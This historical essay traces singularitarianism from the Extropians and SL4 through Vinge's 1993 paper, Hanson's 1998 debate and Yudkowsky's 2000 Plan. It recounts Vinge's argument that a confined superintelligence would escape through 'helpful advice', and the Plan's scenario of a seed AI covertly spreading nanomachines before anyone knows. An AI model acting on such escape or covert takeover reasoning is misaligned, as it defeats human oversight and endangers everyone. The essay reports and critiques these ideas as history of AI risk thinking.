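# From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute: how singularitarianism divided into acceleration and safety camps

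## Who were the Extropians and the SL4 list, and what did they mean by the Singularity?

Singularitarianism is the view that people can create minds more intelligent than any human, and that doing so would be good and is worth working towards. It took shape in the 1990s on the mailing list of the Extropians, a small, mostly Californian movement of technological optimists. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer of about twenty who was known from that list, founded the Singularity Institute with a few others to build such a mind. Within a few years he had concluded that such a mind would by default destroy humanity, while others from the same circle kept their original hope. This disagreement continues in today's arguments over artificial intelligence (AI). The safety camp holds that superintelligence endangers everyone unless somebody first solves a hard problem, while the acceleration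 camp regards delay as the greater danger.

### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

The central argument is older than the movement. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1965, and Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, quoted it at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human thought far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before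 2000.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Later accounts mostly omit this sentence, as a Gizmodo article noted. The first statement of the idea thus included both haste and the worry about control.

Vinge wrote his own paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvement of the brain. He argued that this would matter because intelligence sets the pace of everything else. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times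 faster. A mind that ran such experiments much faster still would make the future as different from human history as human history is from that of the animals. Vinge named this event the Singularity, by analogy with the point at which a mathematical or physical model breaks down. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in conversation for the ever faster progress of technology, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches.

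Vinge wrote that the physical extinction of humanity "is one possibility" after the Singularity, and perhaps not the most frightening one, since minds of roughly human ability might also be kept as components, with no more freedom than signal-processing equipment. He thought Good's hope of a docile machine was empty, because a machine that intelligent would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted the safeguards that people had proposed. Eric Drexler, who founded the study of molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom), wanted to confine superhuman minds and examine their output before using it. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and sooner or later the prisoner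 would come up with "helpful advice" that also let him escape. Vinge thought fixed rules in the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and human competition would favour the rival. He made the same objection to legal bans, arguing that each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that another gets it first.

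Vinge admitted that all this rests on analogy. He concluded that people could not prevent the Singularity but could still influence its starting conditions. He had hoped that improving human minds with computers would be safer than building artificial ones, but he said he could not show this. One of his readers had remarked that enhanced individuals would form a rather sinister elite. A mind built from scratch might even be kinder than one that evolution had shaped for fighting.

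### The Extropians

Five years earlier, in the late summer of 1988, two graduate students in Los Angeles, Max More and Tom Bell, had produced fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and went to California for a doctorate on personal identity. Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, had coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder, to mean growth in intelligence, energy, vitality and opportunity. According to Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, an e-mail list followed in 1991, a first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved onto the web in 1997. Sources disagree about when More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute, which ran these ventures. Vita-More (2006), in *Extropy Institute's Future*,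 gave 1990, and as the institute's president she had access to its records; *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives 1992.

The group was never large. When the journalist McClellan visited for the British newspaper the *Observer*, he found about 360 paid-up members, another 500 or so people following the mailing list, and a headquarters in an upstairs room of More's flat (*The Tomorrow People*, 1995).

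More set out the members' shared beliefs in a document that he revised every few years. The version he posted to the list, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), has five headings. *Boundless Expansion* calls for more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and "perpetually overcoming constraints on our progress and possibilities". *Self-Transformation* calls for continual moral, mental and physical improvement. *Dynamic Optimism* means "fueling dynamic action with positive expectations". More distinguished it from faith, which he thought makes people wait for a better future when they should be producing one. *Intelligent Technology* is the means of overcoming biological limits. *Spontaneous Order*, the political principle, means "supporting decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes". By September 1998, More had drafted *Extropian Principles 3.0*, which had seven principles,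 and was asking the list to criticise them.

The 1996 text mentions the Singularity only once, as something that lies ahead "in the eyes of some of us". The stated goal is posthumanity, by which More meant that existing people would gradually and by choice change themselves into beings with far greater capacities, and would eventually merge with their machines. He favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence promises not to stifle progress or cringe before the unfamiliar. He has only scorn for environmentalists who predict catastrophe.

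Cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, was the most practical expression of these beliefs and brought in many of the recruits. More had been the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor. One regular told McClellan that after a car crash she had arranged to be frozen, and that this had led her to the Extropians. For someone who doesn't believe in an afterlife and expects medicine to conquer ageing within a century or so, freezing offers a chance of revival that burial does not.

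The Extropians' politics were libertarian. More told McClellan that people polluted the air and the oceans because nobody owned them, and that private owners would use them more economically. His *Principles* describe a society moving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards independent agents whose plans the market coordinates. *Extropy Institute Closes*, a notice in the American libertarian magazine Reason, stated that the institute formally avoided any particular political philosophy, which can be true only in the sense that it backed no party. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, reported that their doctrine explicitly ruled out socialists, and he called the movement "libertarian transhumanism". Transhumanism is the wider view that people may use technology to go beyond human biological limits.

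Goertzel also identified a problem that later mattered more than the politics did. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom the Extropians admired and who gave the keynote address at their first conference, expected robots to supersede humanity and did not seem to mind. In 1993 he told an interviewer that people would fall away like the second stage of a rocket, and that only what remained mattered in the long run. More envisioned humans becoming posthuman and overflowing with benevolence. Goertzel could not reconcile the two views and thought the contradiction was both the movement's central weakness and a source of its energy. He allowed that Moravec had been playing devil's advocate. Still, the *Principles* do not say whether a future with splendid machines and no people would count as success, so an Extropian could in good conscience answer either way.

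Outsiders mostly learned of the group through the press. Ed Regis, an American science writer, attended the 1994 conference, and his article in *Wired* that year made the Extropians much more visible. One detail people remembered from it was the Extropian handshake. Sandberg (2001) described it in a list post: two people mesh their fingers, throw their hands into the air and let go. Morrow confirmed that Regis had the mechanics largely right, called the whole thing very silly, and added that humour had been a large part of the early gatherings. More (2001) endorsed Morrow's message in *Re: Extropian handshake*. The portraits of the time, with their invented surnames and talk of a Californian cult, should be read with this humour in mind.

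The institute closed in May 2006. Vita-More announced that the board considered its mission "essentially completed" and wanted to turn to the Proactionary Principle, More's rule for weighing the dangers of a new technology against the harm of restricting it.

The mailing list outlived it. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent searchable edition, counts some 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects from Mars and cryonics to morality and AI. With the successor list, the total is 256,000. Several of the authors became well known for other things. The archive holds posts by Robin Hanson, an economist already promoting betting markets for forecasting; Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on transhumanism and later an Oxford researcher; and Yudkowsky. The searchable edition also names four others, but the evidence for them is less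 direct because it takes their names from Wikipedia: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*; Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, whose work on digital money came before or alongside Bitcoin; and the cryptographer Wei Dai. However, Dai hosts an index of the archive, and Bostrom, Finney and Szabo were among the people Hanson thought worth inviting to a debate on the Singularity he organised in 1998.

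### The debate of 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test the concept. He asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, including Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself, but Finney and Szabo did not. Vinge answered each of them in writing, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list. Hanson arranged for Vinge and the commenters to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line (Hanson, *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, 1998).

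Vinge noticed that the commenters mostly accepted that someone could build a machine of human intelligence, which audiences elsewhere usually doubted. They objected instead to his claim that humans could not know what superhuman minds would be like.

Yudkowsky had defended an extreme form of the claim on the list two years before, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He started from a definition of smartness in which a mind builds complicated thoughts out of primitives, the things it grasps in one go. He then imagined a mind with vast computing power that turned every complicated thought of the previous generation into a primitive. It would perceive the whole of human knowledge at once, as a person takes in a picture, and would build its own thoughts from there. He called such a being a Power, a word from Vinge's fiction. A human brain could follow it only by simulating it step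 by step, over billions of years. He granted that nobody knew whether really new kinds of thought would appear at that level, and he cheerfully admitted to having invented the scheme in about thirty seconds.

Damien Sullivan, another list member, took the opposite side. He argued that any mind capable of general reasoning can in principle follow any other, and that a Power differs from a human as a new personal computer differs from an old one, in speed and memory. Yudkowsky could accept most of this and still keep his position, because no human could in practice understand a proof that takes a billion years to read. Much of their disagreement is about whether "can understand" means in principle or within a human lifetime.

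Hanson's objection was harder to answer. Vinge had compared humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. A creature that can think abstractly, he said, can understand minds well above its own, at least in outline, and a society of such creatures can understand more than any one member. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" and begged Vinge to disown it.

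Hanson also had doubts about the intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine takes a year to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and each such gain speeds up the next round by 1 per cent. The second round takes 1/1.01 of a year, the third 1/1.01², and infinitely many rounds would take 101 years in total, so the machine's intelligence would exceed any limit within that time. This assumes that each round is equally hard. If each is 1 per cent harder than the last, the gain in ability cancels out, every round takes a full year, and the machine improves by a steady 1 per cent a year. Hanson thought increasing difficulty was the normal case, since designers make the easy improvements first. Computers had for decades made chip engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

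Max More, the founder of the Extropians, also doubted the intelligence explosion. He expected machines to reach human ability but considered the step from there to superintelligence much less certain. He thought even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so the world would see an impressive surge rather than a sudden break.

Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had run together: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what followed. He rejected the third and thought it harmful, because people who believe they can foresee nothing have no reason to try to make things turn out well. He argued that much could be predicted from a superintelligence's goals, which its makers would be able to choose. In his view, it would not rebel and adopt a worthier goal merely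 because it was intelligent. It might turn the universe into park benches if someone were foolish enough to build it that way. An outcome nobody intended would require a serious mistake by the builders. The idea that high intelligence can go with almost any goal later became central to the safety camp's case, though the usual illustration is a machine bent on making paperclips, which comes from Bostrom's later work. The camp also came to think the builders' mistake was far easier to make than his 1998 wording suggests.

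Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, only an intuition that superhuman minds would remain unknowable. He wrote that the more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a human's but have extraordinarily good intuition, because an enormous amount of unconscious machinery would be feeding it answers.

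He still had fears, however, and told the novelist David Brin that his Singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity. He expected the change to come very fast but hoped it would be slow, because a slow one would be "ever so much safer". He described to Sandberg a race between two states to build a superhuman intellect, both convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. The race would come down to a few final hours in which each side took enormous chances, and he thought that might really end in extinction.

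In his contribution, Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and practically unavoidable. Vinge admitted that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!" but distrusted the feeling. He explained that many successful ideologies have included the claim that their cause is both good and guaranteed by history, whether or not it was true, though he added that it sometimes is.

### Shock levels, SL4 and the word "singularitarian"

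Arguments at this level were hard to hold on an open list where newcomers kept arriving. Yudkowsky described the problem with a scale of "future shock," the writer Alvin Toffler's term for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. The scale ranks people by what they can contemplate calmly. Someone at level 0 is comfortable with the technology of ordinary life. Level 1 includes virtual reality and living to a hundred, and level 2 adds medical immortality, travel between planets and extensive genetic engineering. Level 3 adds nanotechnology, human-level AI and uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain into a computer. Level 4 is the Singularity itself, with the end of life as anyone has known it.

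*Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, told readers that they had probably found their level if the ones below seemed boring and the ones above seemed flaky. The scale measures comfort with ideas and does not directly measure belief in them. A former Singularitarian made this point in the discussion of *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* when he said he could happily talk through any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. Still, putting the Singularity at the top of the scale flatters people who reach that level. It encourages them to attribute objections to the objector's nervousness, even though some of the best objections of 1998 had come from Hanson and More, whom nothing on the scale would have shocked.

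In February 2000 Yudkowsky started a separate mailing list, called SL4, for people at the top level. The Extropians list covered topics such as cryonics, tax and Mars, while people on SL4 took the possibility of superintelligence for granted and discussed its consequences. According to a participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky believed most people could not think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already knew, and he meant the new list for coherent discussion of the most shocking technology. The main subject was artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any kind of thinking, and whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The participant eventually agreed, but notes that some of the others never have.

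The memoir was written from memory more than twenty years later and gives hardly any dates, so it is better evidence of what the list argued about than of when Yudkowsky took that side. The writer remembers Finney, Hanson, More, Drexler, Goertzel and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, as the big names of the period, but is unsure which of them were on SL4. After a couple of years the list grew quieter and the regulars moved to live chat.

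They called themselves "singularitarians", a word coined by Mark Plus, whom McClellan had listed among the notable Extropians in 1995. Yudkowsky then narrowed its meaning in his *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000, according to *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum he later founded. In the *Principles*, a Singularitarian thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about, for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Later writers used the word more loosely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied it to himself in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book about technology improving the world, and others have used it for anyone who predicts a Singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

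In 2000 the narrow sense applied to a handful of people with a shared plan. That September, Goertzel described Yudkowsky as one of the more interesting young Extropians, who wanted to skip work on life extension, nanotechnology and other technologies and build a machine clever enough to work them out. Goertzel reported that discussion on a "Singularitarian" e-mail list had already led to an institute to build it.

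## Why did the first singularitarians want superintelligence as fast as possible?

The e-mail list that Goertzel mentioned opened in April 1999. In *LIST*, his announcement to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that Singularitarians wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible" and needed a place to pool their time, brains, influence and money. He had repeatedly heard complaints that the Extropians list neglected what to do now, that nobody on it had the means to do anything, and that too many of its messages were poor. People had to apply to join the new list, and he hoped to attract AI researchers, science-fiction authors and, above all, Internet tycoons. Because the movement had plenty of brains but little money, he would lower the standard of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who thought he or she might be interested. In March, he had told a fellow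 Extropian that being a Singularitarian was, for the time being, about money.

The charter barred members from discussing whether a future was desirable in principle and let them raise ethics only briefly, for instance to oppose a specific proposal. Yudkowsky sent all other such discussion back to the Extropians list. The rule was reasonable for a working group, but it also meant that the people planning to build a superintelligence took the value of doing so as settled. The case for speed therefore has to come from what Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere.

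### The plan of January 2000

Yudkowsky published most of that case on 1 January 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) he described a route from the technology of the day to a mind greater than human, and in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) he explained what Singularitarians believed and why. The surviving copies date from April 2001 and contain later changes, including notes about events of July 2000 and probably the remarks in the Principles on Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay so. His message announcing the Plan to the Extropians, *SITE* (2000), has the original summary and list of contents. In it he already proposed using open-source software to start an AI industry and gave 2010 as the target date.

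Yudkowsky worked out the Plan backwards from the seed AI he had described in 1998, a program that starts below human level but can redesign itself until it passes that level. He asked what would have to exist before anyone could build it, and his answer began with a new programming language called Flare. Flare programs and data would both be written in XML, a text format that lets anyone label any item, so that people and machines could annotate a program to explain what its parts were for. He had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". He could write the first AI programs in Python, an existing language, so they did not strictly need Flare. But Flare was easier to explain than an AI, and he expected it to attract programmers and give the project credibility.

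The next step was Aicore, an open-source framework for AI programs. It consisted of modules, each covering one field of knowledge. A module had to represent the things in its field, notice simple facts about them, understand how they served a purpose, and invent a design to meet a given goal. A programmer who wanted an AI for cash-flow analysis would write only the cash-flow module, and Aicore would supply the general reasoning. Aicore was modeled on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced new results in game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky regarded Eurisko as the only attempt ever made at a whole artificial mind. He found this "oddly comforting" because it left no long history of failure to explain, but he reached this conclusion by not counting the field's other failures as attempts.

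Yudkowsky thought no private project could afford to write a mind alone, so the third step was to build an industry. Earlier AI companies had promised to replace human experts, but he wanted to offer cheaper software. People have a visual cortex but no part of the brain for computer code, so a human programmer resembles a blind painter working dot by dot, and an AI with a "codic cortex" could help. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would persuade firms to adopt Aicore and pay for improvements, much as firms had built a business around the free operating system Linux. This work would also be a step towards a machine that understood itself, because an AI that could translate any program into Flare and back into fast machine code could read and improve its own code.

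At that point a dedicated team would turn the best version of Aicore into the seed AI, which Yudkowsky called Elisson. They would run it on their own machines if these were powerful enough, and otherwise "quietly" rent a supercomputer for a few days for perhaps two million dollars. He expected Elisson to pass through the human level quickly, because near that level it would become a better programmer and so make a better next version. He saw no reason for it to stall where evolution happened to have left humans. This does not answer Hanson's 1998 objection that each improvement may be harder than the one before. Yudkowsky considered a slow passage unlikely and planned very little for it.

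The AI would then take over the project. It might develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, using a small laboratory in the institute's basement. Tiny machines would spread unseen until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The rest of the world would not learn what had happened until then.

The schedule allowed up to a year for the first version of Flare, two to three years for an Aicore that did something impressive, and four for one with many users. The work would take six more years after that, finishing in 2010. Yudkowsky preferred 2005, but conceded that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt had become "a touch unrealistic", and he called all the development times wild guesses. He estimated that about $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would keep it running for three years. The money would pay for two programmers, including himself. He hoped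 that foundations and Silicon Valley millionaires would later fund many more through donations to a tax-exempt institute.

Yudkowsky also planned for opposition. If American legislators got in the way, the project would move to Australia or, if necessary, China, and it should be able to switch to anonymous contributors who sent in their code encrypted. The work would be easiest if politicians did not interfere and the public was worrying about something else. He doubted that these conditions would last, because he thought the idea of the Singularity was too powerful to stay within a small circle.

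### The Singularity Institute

In the Plan, Yudkowsky had written that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as founder. He saw his task as designing the AI, and asked readers with energy, charisma and a talent for organisation to get in touch. In July 2000 he and two fellow Singularitarians, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute to accelerate the arrival of AI.

Yudkowsky changed the strategy almost at once. In notes he added to the Plan, he called much of it obsolete. The institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source, the industry might prove unnecessary, and a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He said he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had expected. If it proved harder, the old plan would be the fallback. The change removed the longest part of the Plan, along with the thousands of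 outside programmers who would have seen the work as it progressed. The Plan already called for a small group to carry out the final run quietly, because Yudkowsky had dropped an earlier idea of spreading it over the Internet, where it might attract protest or regulation. Under the new strategy, the years of development before the final run would also be out of public view.

Some people on the Extropians list were unimpressed by the predicted dates. That October, Andrew Lias wrote that people working on human-level AI had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with overconfident estimates, and that many outsiders considered the venture a joke as a result. Another member, Eugene Leitl, quoted him with approval.

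### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry mainly because he expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive before superintelligence and lead to a war that could kill everyone. In the Plan, he argued that nanoweapons would lack the features of nuclear weapons that make nuclear war unlikely. Powerful organisations would rush to develop military uses and try to keep the technology from everyone else, and whoever had it would turn to blackmail or attack. Yet he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take. His forecast of extinction therefore rested on a general view of arms races and the judgement that attack would be much easier than defence.

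In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He put the most realistic date for a seed AI at 2020 and expected the war before 2015. At the most optimistic, his own project might succeed in 2006, while the war might come as early as 2003. On the realistic dates, the war would kill everyone at least five years before AI arrived. People would survive if AI arrived close to its most optimistic date and the war came at its realistic one, and the Plan was an attempt to bring about that combination.

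In an appendix to the Plan, Yudkowsky estimated when nanotechnology would arrive if nobody intervened. He gave a 95 per cent chance that it would come between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. If the remaining probability in each case is split equally before and after the range, and the years in between are filled in with straight lines, an AI that arrives in 2020 has about one chance in forty of preceding nanotechnology. One that arrives in 2010 has about a 63 per cent chance, and one that arrives in 2005 nearly 90 per cent. This is why he set the target at 2010 and wanted 2005. He added that recent breakthroughs had led him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier, which reduces the chances of a project that finishes in 2010 to even odds at best.

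The same dates led Yudkowsky to favor building an AI. Many Extropians would have preferred the first superhuman mind to be a human one, uploaded to a computer and enhanced. Yudkowsky expected uploading in 2040. It requires machines that can work inside a living brain, and people could make weapons with much cruder ones. In January 2000 he told the list that an AI could run on Blue Gene, the supercomputer IBM was developing. He also didn't think an enhanced human would be safer. In October 1999 another member, Xiaoguang Li, summarized his understanding of the argument in a message to which Yudkowsky replied. Li wrote that because evolution is messy, a mind that grew out of a human one would be no more likely to be benevolent than one designed from scratch.

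The list member who wrote as den Otter disagreed with most of this. Responding to the March figures, he said Yudkowsky overrated the danger of nanotechnology, which he considered fairly stupid technology in the hands of fairly stupid people, and underrated the danger of Powers, the vastly superhuman minds Yudkowsky proposed to create. He compared the two dangers to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". People would be completely at a Power's mercy, he argued, and no human could predict what it would do. He proposed to leave for Mars before the war and to delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become a Power himself.

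Yudkowsky replied within hours that a Mars colony was impractical. He argued that if only one person could ever become a Power, everybody would sabotage everybody else, and that den Otter's own chance of being that person started at one in six billion and could never exceed one in a hundred. An AI might well turn out friendly and raise everyone up together, he argued, whereas nanotechnological goo would certainly not spare anybody. He concluded that people had a better chance of getting whatever they wanted if they created an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

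Yudkowsky's reply works against den Otter's plan, because den Otter's odds of getting what he wanted were like those of winning a lottery with six billion tickets. But it does not answer den Otter's comparison of the two dangers, and it depends heavily on when the war would happen. If waiting means nearly certain death, even a poor chance of surviving with the AI is better. Yudkowsky could therefore make his argument without estimating the probability that a superintelligence would be hostile, and he gave no estimate.

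No nanotechnological war came before 2015, and by then nobody had built the machines that would have fought it. If Yudkowsky's figures had left out the war, or put it in 2050, an AI that arrived in 2020 without any special effort would have come soon enough. People could have used the extra years to find out whether the AI would be friendly, and the probability that it would be, which he had been able to ignore, would have become the most important number. A project that rushed to finish by 2005 would have taken whatever risk the AI carried to escape a danger that didn't exist. The wrong date does not by itself prove that waiting would have been right, since other disasters are possible and people keep dying in the meantime. But Yudkowsky knew how much the date mattered, and wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

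Yudkowsky considered what to do if nanotechnology came first. Some of humanity might survive in space stations that others had designed in advance. A crude seed AI could also be written in advance, to run on the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He thought this was the most effective precaution. He also proposed keeping a store of AI knowledge in Australia, so that survivors of a nuclear war could start again with an advantage. A year earlier, a list member had pointed out that a nuclear war fought before nanotechnology arrived would only delay the Singularity by a few decades. Yudkowsky answered that he doubted humanity's chances would be better the second time, that its main hope was "a quick kill via AI", and that he would like to ask everyone not to start a nuclear war deliberately.

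### Why not slow nanotechnology down?

On the March figures, AI would arrive about five years too late. Delaying nanotechnology by five years would have closed this gap just as well as speeding up AI. In the Principles, Yudkowsky asked why he had not made his life simpler by working to hold nanotechnology back. He answered with a principle he called Nonsuppression, under which Singularitarians do not try to stop other people from developing a technology, even one they expect to destroy the world. By suppression he meant coercion, or crushing competitors instead of converting them, and he allowed it against a project that attacked first.

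One of Yudkowsky's arguments was that for every person in the community who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another who loved nanotechnology and was sure that AI would exterminate humanity. If each tried to sabotage the other, both would lose, and the future would pass to organisations with less foresight. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each pursue an advantage both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Mutual restraint is sensible when both sides' fears are about equally well founded and both would lose roughly the same by holding back. Yudkowsky's own position was much less balanced, because he thought one of the two technologies was on course to kill everybody within fifteen years.

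Yudkowsky also thought suppression would fail. If the Western democracies slowed or banned nanotechnology, he argued, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead, just as Hitler might have won the war if the Allies had refused to build nuclear weapons. He applied the same reasoning to the Singularity as a whole, arguing that the coercion needed to delay it significantly would push the key technologies into secret projects. Vinge had made a similar argument about legal bans in 1993. The Plan is some evidence that Yudkowsky was right, because he was preparing to move his own project abroad or underground if a government tried to stop it.

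The nuclear comparison supports Yudkowsky less than he supposed. In the same passage, he fully favoured suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons and objected only to suppressing their development. Governments can slow the spread of these weapons because making them takes rare materials and large plants that are hard to hide. Whether anybody could slow AI or nanotechnology likewise depends on what it takes to build them. Yudkowsky expected a small team with a rented supercomputer and a few laboratory instruments to be enough. If he was right, a ban is hopeless, but if the work needs enormous installations, a ban looks much more like arms control. His argument is also against coercion, so it gives a project that could choose to go slowly no reason to hurry unless a rival is close behind.

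He feared most that one ban would lead to others. He compared a campaign against a single technology to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. Any congressman who looked into nanotechnology would soon discover AI and the alteration of human brains, so a campaigner who asked for a Nanotechnology Safety Act would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". This is a plausible guess about legislators, but it counts against regulation only for someone already convinced that AI should go ahead at full speed. Anyone else might welcome a law that slowed both dangerous technologies.

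Yudkowsky's last argument appealed to modesty. He argued that humans evolved with emotions that make them untrustworthy judges of great ends, so they need rules they will not break even for a good cause. He could not presume to know better than the people working on nanotechnology, and AI might need the computers they could build. This is the best of his reasons, but it fits badly with the rest of the programme, because he was too unsure of his own judgement to ask for a law yet proposed to switch on, without telling anyone, a machine that would settle the future of the whole species.

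He seems to have partly known that he had not reached this position by argument alone. He wrote that the Singularitarians had inherited it from libertarian science fiction and the Extropians' distrust of the state, and noted that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument". In both documents he illustrated the position with his father's saying that a modern government in Henry Ford's day would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry.

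### The cost of waiting, and a Singularity without humans

Yudkowsky would have wanted to go fast even without a deadline. He wrote in the Principles that about 150,000 people die every day and that most of the living get by in quiet desperation. He listed child abuse, poverty, tyranny, old age and much else, and said he could bear to think about them because he was working to end them all, permanently. He thought a friendly superintelligence would do this and then let everyone grow in mind and ability without limit, an outcome he called Apotheosis. If it were delayed, many people already alive would die of old age first. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to survive until it came.

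At that rate some 55 million people die in a year, and if a superintelligence would have saved them, each year of delay means that many more deaths. This argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, so it still held after the forecast failed. But it does depend on what the superintelligence does. A hostile one would kill the six billion people then alive, more than a hundred times as many as die in a year, including everyone haste was supposed to save. The daily deaths are therefore a strong reason to hurry only if hurrying adds very little to that danger.

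Yudkowsky argued that delay would gain nothing. If humanity lasted another thousand years, someone would eventually build a greater mind despite any safeguards, and the species could not stay at its present level forever. Leaving the matter to a later generation would not change the basic choice. He may well have been right that the choice has to come someday, but it does not follow that it would be the same choice. A later generation might understand far better how to make such a mind friendly, or might understand no more than he did. Even if the choice is inevitable, that does not help us decide which is more likely.

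Yudkowsky's last reason applied even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including the people who built it. He called this outcome a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought that all of humanity might still share it as a goal. Dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war, though he considered it far less attractive than Apotheosis. Under the heading of Globalism, he required that a Singularitarian who expected the Singularity to wipe out humanity also expect to die with the rest. He added that anyone who wanted a private Singularity was not a Singularitarian.

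The Extropians had admired Moravec, who did not seem to mind if robots replaced people, but they had not decided whether they agreed with him. Yudkowsky was prepared to accept the replacement, provided the successor was better. At one time he had been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely moral. Without that belief, there is no reason to call the successor better, and nothing to console the dying. He also compares extinction by a superior mind to death from old age or war, but people who die of old age usually leave others behind them, and a species that never built the machine could go on for a long time. The consolation is also hard to reconcile with his argument from the daily deaths, since he treats the lives of four grandparents as a reason to hurry and then, in the next paragraph, is willing to lose everybody's.

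### An argument fitted to a plan

*Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky's essay about his early mistakes, describes how he came to believe in the race. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle argued against predictions that the Earth was running out of resources. He grew up seeing history as a long contest between the scientists and engineers who had raised everybody's standard of living and the people who had opposed vaccination, anaesthetics and the steam engine. He thought anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits was after easy applause or wanted to stifle it with regulation.

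He still thought in 2008 that this had some merit. He cited estimates that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs but causes at least 20,000 by delaying good ones. He thought his mistake had been to assume that doing the opposite of what the bad people did would make him one of the good people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky dated his first doubts about his optimism towards technology to 1997 or 1998. Extropians were debating whether it would be easy to defend against nanotechnology, and some proposed unbreakable walls of diamond. He objected that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had been stronger than defence since 1945. During the argument he realised for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He had always acted as though humanity's future was safe, even though individual people could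 die. He suspected that he had overlooked the danger because he was too fond of what he expected the technology to bring. He then decided that everyone must work on AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already planned to do this, he wrote, "but now, with a different reason".

He was recalling events from ten years earlier and using his younger self as a lesson in how not to think. The documents of the time support his account in one respect. In the Plan he treats the deadline as overriding, but it never leads him to reconsider whether to hurry with AI, and he rules out the other obvious response, slowing nanotechnology, on principle. His argument could still be sound even if he had settled on the conclusion first. But the admission does explain why he left the weakest parts of it unexamined when he was so keen on finding flaws in other people's reasoning.

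### The forecasts as evidence against later ones

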